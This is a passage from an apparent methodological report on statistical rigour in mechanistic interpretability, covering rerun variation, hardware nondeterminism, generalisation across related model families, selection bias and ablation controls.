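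To compare two models, they ran both on 500 passages of general text and encoded the activations at two layers with SAEs trained on the base model. They gave each pair of features, one from each layer, a weight based on the average product of their activations, and kept the 10,000 pairs with the largest weights as edges of a graph. The distance between two models is one minus the Jaccard index of their graphs. A run is "outside" in the last column if it is farther from the base model than any two reruns are from each other.

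| Training | Seeded runs | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
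| GRPO | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

The first row has a fifth SFT model, whose seed controlled only the data order. On average, SFT replaced about 306 of the 10,000 edges, while two SFT runs differed from each other in about 181. Rerunning SFT therefore produces more than half as much change as SFT itself, but the change from SFT is still clearly outside the range of differences between reruns. The result also held when Chen and colleagues trained all the model's weights, and when they replaced the SAE with random directions. This result is about which features are active together, and a causal test of whether the underlying mechanism had changed gave mixed results.

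DPO lies at the edge of its range, and the number of runs outside it doesn't increase with training. GRPO lies within its range, even though training raised accuracy on held-out tasks from 53% to about 89%. GRPO may still have changed the graph. If every run replaced the same 90 edges and another 90 of its own, each run would differ from the base in 180 edges, and any two runs would also differ from each other in 180. No run would then be outside the range, even though training had a consistent effect on 90 edges. The GRPO range is also wider than it should be, because the runs had different lengths and one used a different reward.

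### What k runs can certify

The SFT model from the extra run is 17.8 standard deviations from the average distance between reruns. Under a normal distribution, the p-value would be extremely small, but the standard deviation is estimated from the six pairwise distances among only four runs. Chen and colleagues prove that if all k runs are outside the range, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(k + 1), however large the effect is.

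The null hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes the graph no more than rerunning it does, so the k runs and the base model are k + 1 interchangeable models. A model is the odd one out if all its distances to the others are larger than every distance among the others. Two models, A and C, can't both be the odd one out, because for any third model G, the distance AG would have to be both larger and smaller than the distance CG. Under the null hypothesis, each model is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the base model is the odd one out with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

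Four runs give p ≤ 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all of them were outside, which gives p ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048. If only one particular run is known to be outside, the bound weakens to 1/k.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs are farther from the base than any of the four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into an SFT group and a DPO group of four each, and in two of them the four farthest runs are all in the same group. If the recipes made no difference, the probability of such a separation would be at most 2/70, or 0.029. Chen and colleagues calculated this probability after seeing the data. The recipes also differ in learning rate and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT's objective.

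These bounds assume only that the runs are interchangeable. A t interval can give stronger conclusions from fewer runs because it also assumes the results are normally distributed. In the next table, s is the standard deviation between runs, and the last column shows the chance of including at least one unusual run if a fifth of all runs are unusual.

| Runs | Half-width of 95% t interval for the mean | Lowest certified p, all runs outside | Chance of an unusual run |
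|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0s | 0.33 | 36% |
| 3 | 2.5s | 0.25 | 49% |
| 4 | 1.6s | 0.20 | 59% |
| 5 | 1.2s | 0.17 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.7s | 0.09 | 89% |
| 19 | 0.5s | 0.05 | 99% |

Three runs may be enough to show that a large, consistent effect has a positive mean, if its distribution is roughly normal. In the invented experiment, the mean is 2.7 times s, which just exceeds the confidence interval's half-width for three runs. But three runs have about an even chance of missing a failure that affects one run in five. The number of runs should depend on the claim and a pilot estimate of s rather than on a fixed convention.

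### The same seed on different hardware

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee an identical result. Computers round numbers after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In bf16, a number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. The order may differ between chips, and even between runs on the same chip.

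Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model twice on one machine with the same seed and identical batches of data, using an older and a newer version of their training program. The two runs matched for five steps and then diverged. A fresh run of the older version also diverged from an earlier run of that version on another machine with the same type of chip, so the change to the program wasn't the cause. Small differences like these make each rerun a real repetition, but a published seed may not be enough to reproduce a model.

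The type of GPU caused a more serious problem. The graph of the unchanged base model could be reproduced exactly on one type of GPU, but graphs built on two different types were 0.0367 apart, about as far apart as graphs from two training runs. Chen and colleagues suspect that rounding reorders the edges near the cut-off of 10,000. In an earlier version of the study, the base graph and most of the fine-tuned graphs came from different types of GPU. In that version, the number of DPO runs outside the range rose from zero to two to four as training got longer, and they attributed the rise to training length. When they rebuilt all the graphs on one type, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew that interpretation.

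More seeds wouldn't have fixed this, because the hardware difference affected every comparison with the base. Experimenters should process both sides of a comparison on the same type of chip and record the type. This evidence comes from a single study. Its hard cut-off probably makes the graph more sensitive to rounding than an ordinary average.

### When only one run exists

For most large models, outside researchers have access to only one training run. They can still make claims about that model, with uncertainty computed over prompts. They can also retrain the parts that take little compute, such as the SAE, the probe or a short fine-tuning stage, and limit their claims about variation across seeds to those parts. Saved checkpoints from one run can't replace reruns, because they share their initial weights and training history.

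A claim about fine-tuning requires the same measurement on the base model. In Chen and colleagues' GRPO model, the top 1% of active features at the later layer received 42.9% of the total edge weight, but the figure was already 42.7% in the base model. A researcher who measured only the GRPO model might attribute this concentration to reinforcement learning.

Estimating one recipe's rerun variation from runs of another is risky. Tulu 3, a public series of models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, has only one DPO checkpoint. Chen and colleagues declined to judge it by the variation among their own DPO runs, which used a smaller model and far less data. The closest public reference is a pair of later Tulu models trained from that checkpoint by reinforcement learning, but these used different algorithms. Even with two proper reruns, the p-value could not fall below 1/3.

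A sensitivity calculation can show how much a broader claim depends on the missing runs. Suppose the experimenters had data only from run 1, where the average fall was 0.74. If run averages are normally distributed around the recipe's mean with a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for that mean is 0.74 ± 1.96s, which excludes zero if s is below 0.38. The experimenters can report this limit and compare it with the variation between runs of smaller models, while stating that the larger model may vary more.

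## When does a finding extend to other models?

Rerunning a training recipe shows how much a finding varies between networks trained with that recipe. A claim about "language models" also covers models that differ in size, architecture, data and developer.

### Describing one model or generalising over many

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. A list of the heads that perform a task in GPT-2 small is enough for idiographic research, but nomothetic research has to specify what another model should have in common with GPT-2 small. Head positions can't be used for this because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even if two separately trained networks have the same architecture and data,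 there is no reason to expect the first head in layer three to do the same job in both.

Trott proposes five senses in which two models can share a mechanism.

| Sense | What the models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job, wherever it is | Each model has a head that attends to the previous token |
| Positional | Its layer or relative depth | The head is about halfway up |
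| Developmental | The point in training when it appears | It appears after about two billion tokens |
| Relational | Its connections to other components | It feeds a particular kind of head in a later layer |
| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Its weights lie in the same region |

Trott considers shared function the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other senses additional evidence. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, are the same across models in four of the five senses. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and work together with a head that attends to the previous token. In the invented experiment, the head is chosen by its function, so a result about it can extend to another model even if the corresponding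 head is in a different layer.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

To try out the framework, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 checkpoints per run, Trott ran the model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, measured each head's average attention to the previous token, and used the highest average as the model's score.

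The timing was consistent across model sizes. In all four, the score rose sharply around step 1,000 (about two billion tokens), and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, and their depth varied more between sizes. The study measured only where heads attend, so it doesn't show that the models use these heads in the same way.

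Larger models started earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak, with p below about 0.001 in each case. With nine runs per size, these differences are unlikely to come from chance variation between runs. But for a claim about how size affects timing in general, the units are the four sizes. Four sizes can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect ordering has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

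Trott also correlated the trajectories of every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that rise once at about the same step will correlate strongly, so these figures add little to the finding about timing. The regression used to explain these correlations has 630 pairs from only 36 models. Each model appears in 35 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

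### The model as the unit of analysis

For a claim about models in general, each independent model counts as one observation, even if you test it on ten thousand prompts. If an effect has the same sign in all n models, the two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. Five models give 0.0625, the same limit as for five templates, and six give 0.031. If one model has the opposite sign, you need nine models in total to reach the 5% level.

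In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller p-value from three model families. They studied what a model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it has learned. Some heads favour the answer in the prompt ("context heads") and others favour the learned answer ("memory heads"). The researchers tried three interventions on each group of heads: amplifying its output, replacing it with an average, and setting it to zero. They applied all six interventions to a base model and its instruction-tuned version in each family. All 36 changes had the predicted sign, and the paper gives p ≈ 2⁻³⁶, or about 10⁻¹¹.

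That figure wrongly treats the 36 results as independent. Replacing the outputs of a group of heads with their average is nearly the same intervention as setting them to zero, and each tuned model inherits most of its important heads from its base. A claim about models in general should therefore count each model family as one unit, which leaves three. Since the researchers predicted the direction in advance, a one-sided test is fair, and it gives p = 2⁻³ = 0.125. Other results give much stronger evidence about these six models. Suppressing five context heads cut the share of answers that followed the prompt by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models, while ablating random late-layer heads changed it very little.

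### How related are the available models?

The formula 2¹⁻ⁿ requires independent models, which are hard to find. Models in one suite, such as Pythia, share training data and design choices. Chat models built from the same base model are not independent either, nor are checkpoints from the same training run. A distilled model is trained on another model's outputs, so it can depend on two earlier models. R1-Qwen-1.5B, the small reasoning model mentioned earlier, started from Qwen's weights and was trained on text generated by DeepSeek's R1.

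These relationships are visible in what models write. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (*PhyloLM*, 2024) gave models 128 short openings, sampled 32 continuations of each, and compared how often two models produced the same first four characters. They used these similarities to build family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models. The method recovered the known tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B and mostly grouped the rest by family. OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which come from different organisations, were partly mixed together, probably because all three were trained on versions of the same web crawl. *LLM DNA* (2025) also recovers much of the known history of model families, using a different measure of functional distance.

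Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 12.7% and 33% of the time, respectively. Some of the excess probably comes from wrong answers that any model would be prone to choose. But on the first leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, with other measured factors held constant. More accurate models also agreed more. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of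 no publicly stated connection between them. Counting developers may therefore overstate the number of independent models.

How much model family matters varies between studies. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families. Accuracy on individual questions correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, and the 17 models were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the benchmark. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities that can't be looked up exactly. Average errors per question correlated at about 0.65 between models after limiting the influence of extreme quantities, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. However, the models came from about nine lineages, so few of the 105 pairs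 were related, and the comparison could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in *Hidden Clones*.

The ceiling on effective observations also applies when the observations come from different models. If every pair correlates at ρ, the ceiling is 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives such a limit for panels of models that judge answers. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, the errors in single answers from different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty such answers provide as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

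As with templates, the calculation should use the ρ of the effect itself, since two models could make the same mistakes and still depend on the head to very different degrees. With four models from each of three families and a ρ of 0.8 for the effect, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 and the effective number of models is 12 / 3.4 ≈ 3.5. Three families are too few to estimate ρ well, so averaging within each family and counting three observations is safer.

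Comparisons of internals suggest that fine-tuned models inherit much of their mechanism from the base model. In Pandere and colleagues' study, eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after instruction tuning, even though tuning greatly changed the behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found that a circuit for tracking which object is where was still present in three models fine-tuned from one base model.

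Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, trained a probe on every head to tell whether an answer was faithful to the supplied text or image. The probes' accuracies, compared head by head, correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 between base models and descendants that also process images. On different datasets, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.64 within the Vicuna family, but only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B. Choi and colleagues conclude that separately trained models don't share these heads. But because heads are numbered arbitrarily, two unrelated models could have identical sets of heads in each layer and still show almost no correlation within layers. The result shows that the models differ in Trott's positional sense, but not whether they differ in the functional sense.

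### What biologists do about shared ancestry

Comparative biologists have the same problem when they correlate two traits across species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) imagines 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. The traits are unrelated within each group, but the groups have different averages. A regression over all 40 species gives a significant slope, although it is effectively a line through two points, the group averages. Felsenstein calculates that the data contain closer to three independent points than 40. A rank correlation doesn't fix this, because it also assumes independence.

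His remedy is to analyse differences, called independent contrasts. He assumes that each trait drifts at random, with a variance proportional to the length of each branch of the family tree, and that branches change independently. The difference between two sibling species then depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between two other siblings. The procedure has four steps:

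1. Take two neighbouring species and compute the difference between them in each trait.
2. Replace them with their common ancestor, estimated as an average that gives less weight to the species on the longer branch.
3. Lengthen the ancestor's branch to allow for the error in this estimate.
4. Repeat until one species remains, then divide each difference by its expected standard deviation.

With n species, this gives n − 1 independent contrasts. As an invented example with models, suppose we want to know whether a head's effect grows with the logarithm of model size. Family P has models with log sizes 1.0 and 1.2 and effects 0.30 and 0.28. Family Q has models with log sizes 3.0 and 3.2 and effects 0.70 and 0.68. Across the four models, log size and effect correlate at 0.99 (p = 0.01), yet within each family the larger model has the smaller effect. The contrasts in (log size, effect) are (0.2,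 −0.02) within each family and (2.0, 0.40) between the family averages. If the expected variance between families is 50 times that between models in the same family, the scaled contrasts correlate at only 0.32 (p = 0.68).

Felsenstein warns that the method requires an accurate tree and a realistic model of change. Both are harder to justify for language models. Distillation and shared data connect separate branches, so the history isn't really a tree. Developers also change models on purpose, often in the same direction. Yax and colleagues note that ancestral models, unlike extinct species, are usually still available for study, so tree-building methods incorrectly place them at the tips. A simpler approach is to give each model family its own random intercept in a mixed-effects model. Linguists do the same for related languages, but *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that this ignores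 the structure within families.

When the tree is uncertain, Felsenstein suggests using only pairs of close relatives that share no recent ancestor with any other pair. This works well for questions about fine-tuning, where each pair can be a base model and its tuned version. Pandere and colleagues' three families provide three such pairs. When the prompt stated a false fact in one short sentence, the share of answers that followed it fell by 41, 43 and 50 percentage points with tuning. Felsenstein recommends the sign test for such pairs because different pairs may have had different amounts of time to diverge. Here it gives a two-sided p = 0.25. A t interval for the average reduction runs from 33 to 57 points, but it assumes that the three reductions come from one normal distribution.

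### Fixed cases, random draws or a small meta-analysis

Suppose the experimenters ablate the name-copying head in four models from unrelated families. They measure average falls of 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.02 from that model's own set of templates. The mean across models is 0.40, but its uncertainty depends on how they treat the models.

| Question | Treatment of the models | 95% interval |
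|---|---|---|
| What is the average fall in these four models? | Fixed cases | 0.38 to 0.42 |
| What is the average in the population they come from? | Random draws | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| What fall should we expect in one more model? | Random draws | −0.20 to 1.00 |

If experimenters treat the models as fixed, they can give each one its own estimate and interval, but they can't draw conclusions about a fifth model. They can if they treat the models as random draws, provided the models resemble draws from a population somebody can describe. The interval for the next model's effect is then m ± t·s√(1 + 1/k), where m is the mean effect, s is the standard deviation of the effects across the k models, and t is the critical value with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Here it includes zero even though all four effects are positive. The average effect in the population can be clearly positive while the sign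 of the effect in the next model remains uncertain.

A random-effects meta-analysis is a version of the second approach for estimates of unequal precision. It writes the estimate from model i as

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i,

where u_i is the model's true deviation from the population mean μ, with variance τ², and e_i is the error from using a limited number of prompts, with variance s_i². Each model gets a weight of 1/(τ² + s_i²). Suppose one model has a standard error of 0.01 and another 0.10. If we assumed that all models had the same true effect, the first would get 100 times the weight of the second. With τ = 0.17, it gets only 1.3 times the weight, because extra prompts don't make a model more typical of other models. The method needs only an estimate and a standard error from each model, so it can combine published studies that define the effect in the same way.

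With few models, the weak point is τ. The table assumes normally distributed effects and negligible error within each model.

| Models | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Half-width of the interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | 5.0s |
| 4 | 0.57s to 3.7s | 3.6s |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | 3.0s |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | 2.4s |
| 20 | 0.76s to 1.5s | 2.1s |

With three models, the true variation between them could be half the observed value or six times as large. The usual estimate of τ² subtracts the error variance from the observed variance and replaces negative results with zero. If τ is as large as the standard error within each model, the estimate is zero 39% of the time with three models and 32% of the time with four. The interval is then far too narrow, because it is calculated as if the models were identical. Even when the estimate isn't zero, the common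 interval of ±1.96 standard errors is too narrow. For the four models above, it runs from 0.24 to 0.56, while the t interval runs from 0.13 to 0.67. With three or four models, experimenters should plot every estimate, use the t interval, and not interpret a small estimate of τ as evidence that the models agree.

### Predicting new models blind

Experimenters can also test generality by predicting what they will find in models they haven't examined. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a testable prediction from the mechanism, register it before the test data exist, and check it on held-out models. They then intervene on the mechanism with controls and varying doses. Finally, they test whether the claim holds in a new setting without readjusting any parameters.

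Bugaud demonstrated the procedure on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step while updating a list of numbers. The mechanism involved dimensions of that list that don't vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the blind prediction had an AUROC of 0.97. At the threshold chosen in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the true cases. The registered thresholds were strict enough that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed. All 393 interventions on the mechanism broke it, and all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale succeeded.

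Correct predictions don't prove that the proposed mechanism is right. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 models to classify strings of parentheses and used their internal structure to predict which rule each would follow on unfamiliar strings. Some structures predicted the rule even when the model didn't rely on them to carry it out, which is a good reason to keep the intervention stage.

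Researchers can't train 300 large language models for one experiment, but they can test a finding on existing models held out from development. They should hold out whole families, as Yax and colleagues did when they predicted benchmark scores from their similarity measure, because prediction is too easy when the development set includes a related model. They also need a rule for finding the component in a new model, since its position may differ. The rule can be functional, like the one in the invented experiment, or learned. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) fits a mapping from one model's components to another's and uses it to predict the second model's circuit.

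A prediction that is correct in all five held-out model families could still have a success rate as low as 55% in the population of families, at 95% confidence. This lower bound rises to 74% with ten successes out of ten, and to 86% with twenty out of twenty.

### What is the population of models?

All of these calculations refer to a population of models, and a critic could object that no such population exists. Nobody draws language models at random. Companies release the ones that suit their commercial or research aims, and next year's models may be unlike any that exist today. Trott accepts that available models are not a representative sample of possible models, but replies that generalisation is still important, even though this makes it difficult.

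The objection is right that no p-value from today's models covers every possible language model, but researchers can define narrower populations. Training runs of one recipe are a real population, since anyone with enough computing power can produce another. A dated list of models is also a real population, and a random sample from it supports a claim about the share of listed models that have the mechanism, even if the models are related. The choice of list matters a great deal. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that members of a family resemble one another. If two families made up most of a list, a random sample would consist mostly of models from those two. Felsenstein makes the same point about species, noting that 50 drawn at random from 200 that descend from two ancestors still give only two independent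 cases for a question about why traits go together. A list with one model per pretraining run, or per family, would be more informative.

When a population can't be sampled, as with future models, researchers have to use judgment to decide whether a finding extends to it. A finding that holds across models with different data, architectures and developers is more likely to hold in the next model than a finding from six fine-tuned versions of Llama, though there is no formula for how much more likely.

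Trott also considers the objection that automated tools may soon find the circuit in each new model, so nobody will need to extrapolate. That would be enough for an auditor who cares about one model, as long as the tool works on it. But the evidence that it works would come from tests on earlier models, so the tool's accuracy would have to generalise to the new one.

A paper can replace "transformers" with a description of the models it tested, such as "five of six open-weight families released before June 2026, with one base model from each". Readers can then judge how similar their own model is to those.

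## How do selection and weak controls create false findings?

In the invented experiment, the experimenter chooses which head to ablate by applying a rule to separate prompts. But researchers often ablate every head, pick the one with the largest effect and report its effect on the same prompts. Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has a true effect, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. The largest estimate will then be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. A single estimate that far from zero has a p-value of about 0.009, so an experimenter who ignored the other 143 heads would report a clear finding. With the 65,536 features of a large SAE, the largest estimate would average about 4.3 standard errors above zero.

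Estimates from the same prompts usually have correlated errors, which reduces the bias from selecting the largest estimate but doesn't remove it. If every true effect is zero and every pair of errors correlates at 0.5, the largest of 144 estimates still averages 1.9 standard errors above zero.

Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the heads' true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, and each estimate has normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. A head's true effect is then, on average, half its estimate. The largest estimate would be around 0.37 nats, but that head's expected true effect would be about 0.19 nats.

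### Double dipping

Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for using the same data to select something and to analyse it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, read all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 papers (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They don't conclude that the main claims of all these papers are wrong, since the distortion may be small or may not affect the result a claim depends on.

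The bias from selecting and testing on the same data can be very large. In one dataset, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the scans to select the points in the brain that responded differently to any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy, and did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. After they corrected the selection step, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task, and to about 75% for the kind of object.

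The selection had already used both the odd and even runs, so the split between them was not a proper safeguard. Researchers make the same mistake in an interpretability study if they use all the prompts to choose the most informative heads and only then cross-validate a probe on those heads.

### Splitting the sample

The most general remedy is to select heads on one part of the data, the discovery set, and estimate their effects on the rest, the held-out set. This works for any selection rule, including a hunch, and for any dependence between heads. Estimating effects on only half of the independent prompts makes the standard error 1.4 times as large, but experimenters with a prompt generator can usually produce more prompts.

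The errors in the discovery and held-out sets have to be independent, and a random split of prompts doesn't achieve this if the prompts share templates. Suppose there are 20 templates with 50 prompts each, the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the total variance is 1, and half of each template's prompts go in each set. The error variance in each set is then 0.2/20 + 0.8/500 = 0.0116. Differences between templates, which both sets share, account for 0.0100 of this, so the errors in the two sets correlate at 0.86. Even if no head has an average effect on sentences of this kind, the head with the highest estimated effect among 144 independent heads in the discovery set will average 2.3 standard errors above zero in the held-out set, or 5.5 naive standard errors, which ignore the templates. The experimenters should therefore assign whole templates to one set or the other, unless their claim covers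 only those 20 templates.

### Correcting for many tests

If experimenters select one head, or one average over several heads, before using the held-out set, they need only one test there. If they test all 144 heads at the 5% level and none has an effect, they should expect about seven false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each head needs a p-value below 0.05/144, or 0.00035. To reach that, an estimate must be about 3.6 standard errors from zero. The correction keeps the probability of even one false positive below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. It is stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated.

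A max-statistic test accounts for the correlation between heads. The experimenters first average each head's effect within each template. For each template, they then choose a random sign and multiply all 144 heads' averages by it, which preserves the correlation. They record the largest absolute t statistic among the heads and repeat this many times with new random signs. A head passes if its observed absolute t statistic exceeds 95% of those maxima.

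The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the heads reported. To keep this rate at or below 5%, it sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the first k heads. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent. Positive dependence roughly means that a low p-value for one head makes low p-values for others more likely. Helpful and harmful heads may have negatively correlated errors, so this condition may not hold. A stricter version keeps the guarantee under any dependence by dividing the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 5.6 for 144 heads.

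| Method | What it limits | Dependence allowed between heads | Requirement for prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting | Bias from selection | Any | Independent errors in the two sets |
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false positive | Any | A valid p-value for each head |
| Max-statistic test | Chance of any false positive | Any | Independent clusters with symmetric errors |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false positives | None, or positive | A valid p-value for each head |
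| Stricter Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false positives | Any | A valid p-value for each head |

These corrections don't fix a p-value that came from counting prompts instead of templates. The corrections for multiple tests also leave the estimates exaggerated, so an unbiased estimate still requires held-out data. For example, a head with a true effect of 2.5 standard errors passes the Bonferroni threshold only 14% of the time, and when it does, its estimate averages 4.1 standard errors.

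### A head-ablation study with controls

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) applied several safeguards to GPT-2 small and reported what each one changed. In the main task, copying, the prompt lists four random words and then repeats the first three, and the model should produce the fourth. Huang split 200 prompts into two halves of 100 before computing any effects. Huang used a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, only to check whether the selected heads matter specifically for copying.

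The first problem was a faulty ablation, which Huang found while auditing existing code. Each layer of GPT-2 places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, 64 numbers from each, and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them before adding the result to the residual stream. The correct ablation zeroes one head's 64 numbers before the mixing. The faulty version zeroes 64 numbers after the mixing, which removes part of the combined output of all 12 heads. Across the 144 heads, the effects of the two versions correlated at only 0.057, and their top-five lists had no heads in common. Held-out data can't catch this kind of error, because the effects of a faulty intervention can still replicate.

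Accuracy was also a poor measure, because GPT-2 small got every addition problem wrong and 99.5% of the copying prompts right. However, the average log-probability of the right word in the copying task was only −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 44%. Huang therefore ranked heads by the fall in log-probability.

Of the five heads with the largest falls in the discovery half, three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. In the held-out half, ablating one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). Huang compared this figure with two controls, each consisting of 1,000 draws of five heads. Random draws from the whole model averaged 0.029. Matched draws, which replaced each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer, averaged 0.051. No draw of either kind reached 0.412, which gives p = (0 + 1)/(1,000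 + 1), or 0.001.

This p-value shows only that the ranking of heads isn't noise. The ranking was almost the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so the top five heads in one half were bound to be near the top in the other. There are 481 million possible sets of five, so 1,000 random sets were unlikely to include one that ranked as high. The same would happen for almost any task on which heads differ measurably. The controls also average the effects of single ablations, so the result doesn't show what happens when all five heads are removed together.

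Huang applied a harder test, specificity, by subtracting each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying and comparing the average difference for the selected heads with that for random heads.

| Model | Prompts per task | Copying effect minus addition effect | p against random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 200 | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small | 500 | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2 | 200 | 0.492 | 0.001 |

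In the first run, setting the selected heads' output to zero lowered the log-probability of correct sums by 0.273 nats, two thirds of the effect on copying. Much of the effect on copying may therefore be general disruption. This is plausible for heads in the first layer, because every later layer receives their output and zeroing it creates activations that never occurred in training.

After getting a p-value of 0.078, Huang committed in advance to a single larger run, rather than adding data until the p-value fell below 0.05, as researchers may be tempted to do. Huang reported the larger run even though the evidence became weaker. It had more prompts but the same 144 heads. Since this p-value comes from comparing heads with other heads, extra prompts make the estimate of each effect more precise without enlarging the comparison group. Specificity was clear in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative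 of GPT-2, so the negative result may apply only to GPT-2 small. Huang used only one split of the data and one comparison task. The difference between two effects in nats may also mean little when the model can't do one of the tasks at all.

### A control is also a sample

Huang could use 1,000 draws because they reused effects already computed for single heads. When a study ablates several heads together, every draw requires new runs of the model, and many studies use only one draw. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) shows how misleading one draw can be. Xu looked for the induction heads described earlier in this report, using Pythia 1B. The model performed induction correctly on 4.05% of synthetic prompts, and ablating 11 heads with induction-like attention reduced this to zero.

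As a matched control, Xu ablated randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with the same number in each layer. In one draw, accuracy rose to 36.05%, nine times the intact model's. A researcher with only that draw might have concluded that heads in these layers suppress induction. Eight further draws averaged 8.02%, with a standard deviation of 8.20 points and a range from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu ran three more ablations to explain the first draw and found no consistent mechanism.

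The original draw was representative in two other models. It gave 0.90% in OLMo 1B and 6.55% in OLMoE, and eight more draws averaged 1.12% and 6.73%. Xu concludes that one draw is enough when the control has a small effect in the expected direction, and recommends at least five when the effect is large or surprising. That rule is risky because repeating only the controls with large or surprising effects is a form of selection, and because one draw can't show how much draws vary. The lowest draw in Pythia 1B, 0.65%, would have raised no suspicion, although it suggests that random heads matter nearly as much as the selected ones.

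The number of control draws limits the p-value, just as the number of training runs does. With B draws, the p-value can't be below 1/(B + 1). In Pythia 1B, all nine draws left accuracy above zero, so p = 1/(9 + 1) = 0.10. The standard error of the control average measures how precisely that average is known, not how unusual the selected heads are.

A matched control can also be too similar to the selected heads. In OLMoE, ablating four induction heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to zero, and ablating four others from the same layers reduced it to 1.30%. Xu attributes the small difference to the many other heads in these layers that are involved in induction. If so, ablating the control heads removed part of the same mechanism, and the difference understates how much the mechanism matters.

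### Random circuits

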